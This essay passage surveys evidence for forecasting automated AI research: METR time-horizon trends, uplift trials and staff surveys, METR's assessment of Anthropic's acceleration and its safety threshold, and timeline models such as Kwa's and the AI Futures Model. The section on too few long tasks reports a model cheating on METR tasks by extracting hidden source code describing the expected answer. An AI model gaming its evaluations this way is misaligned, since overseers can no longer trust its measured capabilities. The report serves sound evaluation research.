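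Because the forecast depends on the logarithm of the required task length, even large errors in that length shift the forecast by only months. Raising the requirement from one year to three adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the steady pace, and raising it from one year to ten adds only 13 months. The forecast would be much further off if finishing longer tasks did not eventually make AI able to replace a company's engineers. A commenter on Todd's essay gives a reason to doubt that it would: a junior developer who handles tasks of several weeks well is not necessarily as good as a senior developer at planning and guiding a project of a million lines of code. If an AC needs that planning ability, no horizon measured on well-defined tasks would show when an AC had arrived.

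### Too few long tasks

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set. It acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the best models had nearly saturated even the enlarged set. When a model completes most of the long tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of failures. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of more than 12, which is about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

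Cheating by models on test tasks adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on which runs METR counted as cheating and how it scored them.

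Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with allowance for these errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. In the worked example, a factor of 2.3 would move the date by about five months.

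ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the slope of the trend. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the growth in horizons would look slower. The November update addresses the shortage of long tasks more directly by adding longer ones, and the trend continued on them, though their lengths are also partly estimates.

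### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge of a project. METR compares a person doing these tasks to a new hire or a freelance contractor, since an experienced employee could often finish the equivalent work sooner. Much real work also involves other people and isn't scored automatically. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than just whether it passed the tests.

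Ramez Naam, whose case against an intelligence explosion rests partly on the difficulty of real research, argues that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work is huge. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the companies with METR-style horizons he extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

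A constant gap would delay AC but not prevent it. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 20 months at the steady pace. A widening gap would matter more, because horizons on real work would then double more slowly than METR's. Naam says that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Redwood Research had estimated in March that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap was not growing quickly. Four months is a short period for inferring a trend, but the companies' records are closer than any benchmark to the work an AC would have to do.

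Evidence from other fields is mixed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to activities such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth, although from very different levels. But when Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a speed-up across several measures of AI ability, the three that showed one mostly covered programming and mathematics. It notes that computers can easily check answers in those subjects and that companies have aimed their training at them. The seven-month pace may therefore describe a broader range of work than the four-month pace.

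### Whether the trend is quickening

In the worked example, the choice between a steady and an accelerating trend changes the date by 16 months. In models where growth in chips and staff slows, the same choice can move AC from 2028 to 2049. An accelerating trend can reach the required task length before the slowdown takes hold, while a steady one may still have several doublings left, each of which could take years.

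The main argument for expecting doublings to get shorter is that longer tasks may not keep requiring new skills. An agent that can plan a month's work, notice its mistakes and correct them may need little more to do a year's work. If it could recover from every mistake, no task would be too long for it. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula also makes the horizon infinite after 40 months, in June 2029, when the steady trend would still be short of one working year. An agent could have an infinite horizon without infinite ability, as long as it did not fail more often as tasks got longer.

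The record so far shows that the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can finish has clearly fallen, but not that it keeps falling. On the original tasks, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's revised tasks give a doubling time of about three months for models released in 2025, and its November 2026 figure is 3.6 months. If each doubling had been 10% shorter than the last, three doublings would have cut the doubling time by 27%. The measurements are too noisy to rule out such a decline, since METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days.

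At least one forecast that expected the trend to speed up has already proved too fast. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* included a curve in which the 80% horizon, the length of task AI can finish with 80% reliability, reached four hours at the end of 2025. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted in August that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was still at 1.2 hours.

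Some forecasters expect the recent pace to slow. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Companies used little computing power for this at first, so they could increase it quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, the compute used for it can grow only about as fast as the total, so the essay forecasts a return to a seven-month doubling of horizons in 2026 or 2027. Commenters on the essay thought that the 80% horizon had already returned to its earlier growth rate after o3, while the 50% horizon kept growing rapidly. METR's November figure shows no slowdown by late 2026, but one in 2027 remains possible.

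Todd considered the same question in the spring, when Mythos seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months. He thought chance or an unusually large training run explained this better than a lasting acceleration, though he did not rule out the latter.

Part of the dispute is about the choice of scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no known scale measures ability in equal steps, the way Celsius measures temperature. Without one, "exponential" describes growth in the time humans need for the tasks, not growth in ability itself. The date on which AI passes a fixed requirement does not depend on the scale, but anyone who forecasts that date by extending a trend line must assume that progress will stay regular on the scale they chose.

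### Very large tasks that are easy to check

The largest departure from METR's trend is on software tasks that an AI system can easily check itself. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that, by March 2026, the 50% horizon on such tasks that need no new ideas was already between one month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood Research had expected a factor of four, and it thought a factor of more than 100 was plausible.

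It tested agents on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, with one or two hours of written guidance at the start and occasional reminders. One resulting program matched or nearly beat a commercial product in some respects but was worse in others, and it had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low.

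The agents did well because they could write a large set of tests and keep changing the program until it passed. A bad decision usually showed up as a failed test, so it delayed the project but did not ruin it. Easy checking also helps companies train models on such tasks. Redwood Research concluded that progress on these tasks was already speeding up, as expected from the argument about error correction. But it estimated a far lower 90% horizon, of hours or days by the end of 2026.

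The result is weaker evidence about AC than the length of the tasks suggests. Redwood Research also gave its agents the AI research task of improving something that people had already optimized well. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Little AI R&D work is cheap to check and also needs no new ideas. Writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification meets both conditions, but improving a full training run does not, because every check requires an expensive experiment.

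The choice of tasks can therefore matter as much as the trend. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months of progress at the steady pace. In March 2026, Redwood Research's range for self-checking software tasks already included one working year, though at 50% reliability rather than the 80% used in the worked example. Anthropic's engineers were still directing and reviewing Claude's code that May. A required horizon for AC has to specify the kind of work as well as its length. The most relevant kind is ordinary engineering at an AI company, for which there is the least evidence.

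## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

An AI system can do well on test tasks and still do little to speed up a company's development of its next model. Forecasters therefore also try to measure the speed-up inside AI companies, which determines how close AI research is to sustaining itself. Published estimates range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up. Better models and biased answers explain some of this range, but much of it arises because the estimates measure different things.

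### Faster tasks, faster researchers and faster progress

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the people doing AI R&D. Suppose AI lets a programmer write code ten times as fast. If coding used to fill half the programmer's day and nothing else changes, the same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of a day. The programmer can then do about 1.8 times as much work per day, which is a labour uplift of 1.8.

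Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets a strict test for labour uplift from AI. An uplift of 4 means that a company would do equally well if it lost all its AI assistance but every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring. The speed-up has to cover meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Such an uplift is worth more than a fourfold increase in staff, because new staff would duplicate some of each other's work.

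Overall acceleration, the factor by which AI capabilities are improving faster than before, is smaller than the labour uplift. Ryan Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55, so an uplift of 4 multiplies research effort by 4^0.55, or about 2.1, provided that experiment compute grows no faster than it used to. Software then improves about 2.1 times as fast. But AI also improves because companies train it on more chips, and the labour uplift doesn't speed that up. If software and training compute had each supplied half the growth in effective compute, an uplift of 4 would speed up overall growth by a factor of (2.1 + 1)/2, or about 1.6.

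### Trials

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to randomize access to it. In 2025, METR did this with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The tasks came from projects the developers had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

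The slowdown is out of date because the trial used AI tools from early 2025, and it was measured only on developers who already knew their code extremely well. But the trial remains the best reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, because these developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

By February 2026 the result had reversed. METR found that developers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with newer AI tools as without them, and it thought these figures were probably too low. Developers who rely on AI dislike giving it up, so they may stay out of a trial or withhold the tasks on which AI would help them most. The trial would then underestimate how useful AI is. This bias grows as AI improves, and it may eventually become impossible to run a trial that compares AI with no AI on ordinary work.

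One way around the problem is to give every participant AI but vary the model. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

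That is the gain from replacing one model with another, so the uplift over working without AI should be larger, assuming Opus 4.6 helped at all. But making a script run faster is close to the best case for AI, because every attempt can be scored by timing it. If a laboratory got the same gain across all its research labour, software progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula.

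### What staff report

Anthropic's employees have given the highest figures, and these have climbed quickly. In one of the company's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a summary shared by the forum user wunan. The staff figure for Mythos, in spring 2026, was 4x. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November, employees with access to internal models were informally giving a figure of about 12x.

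People may mean different things when they report how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. This gap can appear if people use AI partly for tasks they would not have thought worth doing by hand. Value is closer to labour uplift than speed is, so anyone who treats a reported speedup as labour uplift will overestimate the uplift.

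Those workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Anthropic's figure tripled in about half a year. Its staff have better models and far more computing power to run them on, which could explain part of the difference. Redwood Research still thought it very unlikely that even the figure of 4 was a true labour uplift.

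METR's most detailed criticism of staff surveys concerns one Anthropic used for its February 2026 risk report. The company asked 16 employees, among other things, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The survey measured how close the model was to replacing people rather than how much it sped them up, but many of the faults METR found would affect either kind of question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

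Employees read at the start of the survey that their answers would help the company decide whether to rule out a risk level, and the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 initially gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, but not those who had given reassuring answers. Four of the five then changed their answers to below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR had no evidence of strong pressure, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

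These faults would tend to make the models look weaker than they are, whereas the developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated what AI did for them. Staff surveys can therefore err in either direction, depending on who asks and why. METR still agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on other evidence. This included METR's own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science.

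Counting output avoids relying on people's opinions of the speedup. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies a labour uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

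A simple version of this reasoning treats coding as a fixed share of a researcher's work. If the share is 40% and code output rises eightfold while everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. With a share of one third, it exactly doubles. The weakest assumption is that the quality of the code stays the same. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold increase is equivalent to less than a threefold one, and the uplift at a 40% share falls to about 1.5. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

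### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these methods try to measure how much AI helps people. METR next started from the rate at which the models were improving and tried to determine how much of any speed-up was due to AI. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most thorough outside study of an AI company's research to date.

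A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. A METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) also listed measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds it up, and its forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

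METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached any conclusion about it.

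METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based the public part of this estimate mainly on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| How METR estimated the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
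| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse AECI | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with a doubling. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

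Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could reasonably suggest a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The estimates also rose as newer models appeared. The system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, the system card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR then gave 1.9. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

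METR tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. People were still essential because AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

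The public can check little of this reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, says the redactions included the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The 80% is therefore a judgement by a small group of informed people, which outsiders cannot recalculate.

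The benchmarks have limits too. METR says that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of them, and that it is uncertain how well such scores reflect broader real-world ability. Earlier in 2026, METR reported in one of its *Notes* that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. A doubling on well-specified tasks could come with a smaller change in work that needs human judgement to assess.

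### A later arrival of reasoning models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index for the best models from any company began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes an explanation that requires little or no AI help with research. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, appeared at about the time the index sped up. Epoch AI also found that these models seemed to drive the acceleration in its measures. OpenAI's models account for the change in 2024, while Anthropic's scores did not begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025.

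Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Nostalgebraist questions whether Anthropic's acceleration had a different cause, since large-scale reinforcement learning may have begun producing gains there a year later than at OpenAI.

METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a better training method can speed up progress even if compute grows at its old rate. The explanation also fits the lower figure of 1.4, because if OpenAI had already raised the pace before October 2025, a comparison that includes its models starts from a faster baseline. METR also suspected that something besides AI had helped in late 2025.

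The disagreement is mainly about what has kept the pace up since then. METR had internal evidence about this that nostalgebraist had not seen. Future scores could help settle the question. A one-time change of method should leave Anthropic improving at a new but steady rate, while growing help from AI could make the rate keep rising, though it might not if new ideas became harder to find just as quickly.

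### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI did cause the doubling, Anthropic's researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra calculates this labour uplift from the overall acceleration.

She begins by removing the contribution of training compute, which METR found had not sped up. Let s be the share of past growth in effective compute that came from training compute. Software progress then has to speed up by a factor g, where

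s + (1 − s) × g = 2

If s is one third, g is 2.5, and if s is one half, g is 3. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Labour is only one input to software progress, since researchers also need experiment compute. Cotra gives the two equal weight:

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

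If experiment compute grows as it did before, labour has to rise by the square of g, which is 4 to 9. (Greenblatt's slightly higher weight for labour would give about 3.5 to 7.4.)

Such an uplift would be enough to start the faster pace but not to maintain it. Hiring and chip purchases used to grow just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. A laboratory working twice as fast also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be perhaps 10, but calls the figure very uncertain.

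This last adjustment can be large. Suppose that software efficiency used to triple every year, and that doubling it makes each further gain twice as hard. After six months at double the old pace, efficiency has tripled, whereas at the old pace it would have grown by a factor of 1.73. The laboratory is therefore 1.73 times further along than it would have been, and needs 1.73 times as much research effort to keep its speed. Because labour has half the weight, it must rise by a factor of 1.73², or 3, so an uplift that started at 4 has to reach 12.

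Cotra remarks that her estimate is surprisingly close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff gave. The match only weakly supports either number, because her calculation can produce anything from 4 to 30 with reasonable inputs and would therefore match many survey results. If software had sped up by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2, the uplift in the same example would start at about 6 and have to pass 30 within six months.

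### Tadepalli's reply

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Karthik Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute.

His argument uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. Extra compute is worth more when researchers have more ideas to test. If AI multiplies labour by K and the price of chips stays the same, the company gains by adding experiment compute until that has also grown by a factor of K. Progress then speeds up by

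K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Based on the exponents, AI's help to researchers accounts for 55% of this increase and added experiment compute for 45%. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI, 36% to experiment compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a separate input.

If Tadepalli is right, doubling the pace of software progress also needs a far smaller labour uplift. The table repeats the worked example of that doubling with and without the added compute.

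| Time at double pace | Uplift if compute grows as before | Uplift if compute rises with it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 |
| Six months | 12 | 3.5 |
| One year | 36 | 6 |

An uplift of 36 is hard to believe, even compared with what Anthropic's staff report. If the faster pace has lasted since October 2025, as METR estimates, then either something other than labour helped sustain it, perhaps extra experiment compute, or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than the example assumes.

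It is less clear whether Anthropic could get that much compute. With an uplift of 10, AI's share would fall below half only if the company had more than about 5.4 times as much experiment compute as the old trend would have supplied. With twice as much as the trend, AI's share would be 64%. If Anthropic's main training runs take as small a share of its R&D compute as OpenAI's did in 2024, shrinking them would not have freed much. The company would have had to buy more chips or take them from paying customers, and both become more expensive as the amount grows. With an uplift of 3.5, the requirement falls to about 2.5 times the trend, which is more plausible, and Anthropic's records would show whether it was met.

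The answer also depends on what it means for AI to cause an acceleration. If Anthropic bought more compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then neither the extra compute nor the faster work would have happened without AI, and METR's 80% could be right in that sense. Tadepalli's division is more useful for asking what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing or a government restricted it. He concludes that his result favours rules that limit R&D compute.

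### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The doubling matters to Anthropic's own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company responds as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under the version in force since July 2026, as Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

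- It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly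 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

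METR's main estimate of the acceleration is 1.9, slightly under the policy's threshold of 2, and its interval extends well to either side. The choice of baseline could decide whether the threshold has been met, because the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR compared the past year with an average over 19 months. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason the true acceleration could be lower than it estimated.

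The condition about causes is easier to meet, because AI only has to be a plausible explanation. METR's attribution of about 80% would easily meet it. Tadepalli's 44% might not, because the policy excludes acceleration that comes from compute and does not specify how to count compute that a company buys because AI has made its researchers faster.

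## Models that turn the measurements into dates

To get a date from a measured trend, a forecaster has to decide how the trend will continue and what level the milestone requires. Some forecasters use a formula with three inputs. Others simulate an AI company whose chips, staff and software change over time. The simulations can include feedback, in which better AI speeds up research, but they need more numbers that nobody has measured.

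### Extending the coding uplift

Coding uplift is labour uplift measured for software engineers alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially until a company has an automated coder (AC). An engineer without AI has an uplift of 1, so subtracting 1 leaves only the part that AI adds. The remaining time is then

months to AC = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

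where u is today's coding uplift, U is the uplift when AC arrives, and d is the doubling time in months.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. In the table, only one estimate changes at a time.

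| Estimates | Doublings | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3 months | 4.25 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.25 | June 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo based the doubling time on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Mythos seven months later. The uplift above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. If it had arrived on trend, the doubling time would have been about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly because Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought the growth was slower.

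If employees always exaggerate by the same factor, such as by reporting twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time doesn't change. However, the two surveys used different methods. The first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean.

The forecast date is less sensitive to the required uplift than to the required time horizon. The full AI Futures Model gives a required uplift of 32 in its median case, and using that figure instead of 20 delays AC by less than four months. Lifland and colleagues preferred 20 because the full model leaves out the possibility that AI will do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

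### Kwa's model of gradual automation

The uplift formula has no inputs for chips or staff, so it cannot show what happens if growth in either slows. Thomas Kwa built a model that includes both and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). He spent about 15 hours on the model, which has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

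The model tracks software efficiency, S, and the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do, f:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^v)

The first equation extends Jones's growth equation. L is human labour and C is compute, and the exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much each contributes. As before, β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so dividing L by 1 − f, the share of tasks left to people, gives the labour available for each of those tasks. This is twice as much as without AI at 50% automation, and a hundred times as much at 99%.

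The second equation describes an S-shaped curve. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply automation rises from there.

| Parameter | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| β | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
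| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Kwa calls the values educated guesses, which he took from other models and from asking around. He ran the model many times with values drawn from the ranges, and the median run reached 99% automation in 2032.

The length of that wait depends largely on v, because effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v) to go from 50% to 99% automation. The table shows how long this takes if software efficiency grows fivefold a year, first with fixed compute and then with compute also growing 2.6-fold a year.

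| 1/v | Growth needed | Years, software only | Years, software and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 2.1 | 15,000-fold | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1 million-fold | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 4.2 | 240 million-fold | 12.0 | 7.5 |

The times in the last column are too short for the slower cases, because Kwa expects growth in compute to slow after 2029. His METR colleague David Rein would exclude the fastest cases, those with 1/v below 2.1.

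Feedback from automation shortens the wait. As automation rises from 50% to 99%, the labour available for each remaining task increases 50-fold. With α at 0.21, near the middle of the range, research is then about 2.3 times (50^0.21) as fast as it would have been without the extra automation. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, it would be 8.6 times as fast.

The rising difficulty of finding new ideas counteracts this feedback. With the other exponents also in the middle of their ranges, chips and staff don't grow quite fast enough to compensate, so without further automation the growth rate of S would fall by about a fifth each year. The 2.3-fold gain offsets between three and four years of that decline. Software efficiency in Kwa's runs therefore avoids the runaway growth that some forecasters expect, though in most runs it still increases at least a thousandfold by 2035.

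Kwa's curve also provides a reason for the assumption behind the uplift formula. If people are the bottleneck, the uplift is 1/(1 − f), and rearranging the second equation gives

uplift − 1 = (C × S / H)^v

When effective compute grows exponentially, so does the uplift minus 1. With software and compute growing at the rates in the table, its doubling time is between 4.9 and 13.6 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range, which explains much of the gap between his date and Kwa's. The rest comes mainly from the finish line, since 99% automation corresponds to an uplift of 100 instead of 20. (Kwa's uplift also covers all of AI R&D, while Kokotajlo's covers only coding.)

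Kwa chose several assumptions that push his dates later. His model assumes that AI never automates the last task and that a surplus of work on automated tasks cannot make up for a shortage on the others. It also leaves out any separate effect of superhuman research taste. Even so, he thinks any reasonable model will predict a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. In his model, a later date requires both a slowly rising automation curve and a high β. That conclusion depends on the range for v, which he suggests narrowing by repeating uplift studies or by giving older models the jobs that people now give to newer ones.

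### Automating coding in the AI Futures Model

Earlier simulations of AI progress set their endpoint by comparison with the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a brain-like system, and got a median date of 2050 for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson kept this comparison but added the automation of research, and got 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the faster growth in compute and algorithms since then.

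The AI Futures Model sets the requirement by extending trends in what AI can already do. It simulates a leading AI project whose chips and human staff grow along projected paths. The project's research raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding. This speeds up further research, but the compute available for experiments limits the speedup.

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve like Kwa's, except that it levels off at 105% instead of 100%. The extra five points have no literal meaning, but they make the curve cross 100% at a finite level of capability, so AI eventually does every coding task. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always be better at some tasks. Because the curve crosses 100%, the uplift grows faster than exponentially as AC approaches, although it looks roughly exponential until then.

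The forecasters still have to choose the level of capability at which AC arrives. Until August 2026 they did this only by extending METR's time horizons to a length they guessed an AC would need. They then added two alternatives. In one, they set the present coding uplift and its doubling time, and derive the AC level from the automation curve. In the other, they use the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising about 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project expected revenue growth to slow soon, so it used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year, and then guessed how much revenue an AI company would have when it reached AC.

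Each forecaster weights the three methods, giving uplift the most weight. The methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because he guessed the inputs to all three methods and they share the same projections of chips and staff. The group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its guesses, although it mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

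### Research taste and the feedback that follows

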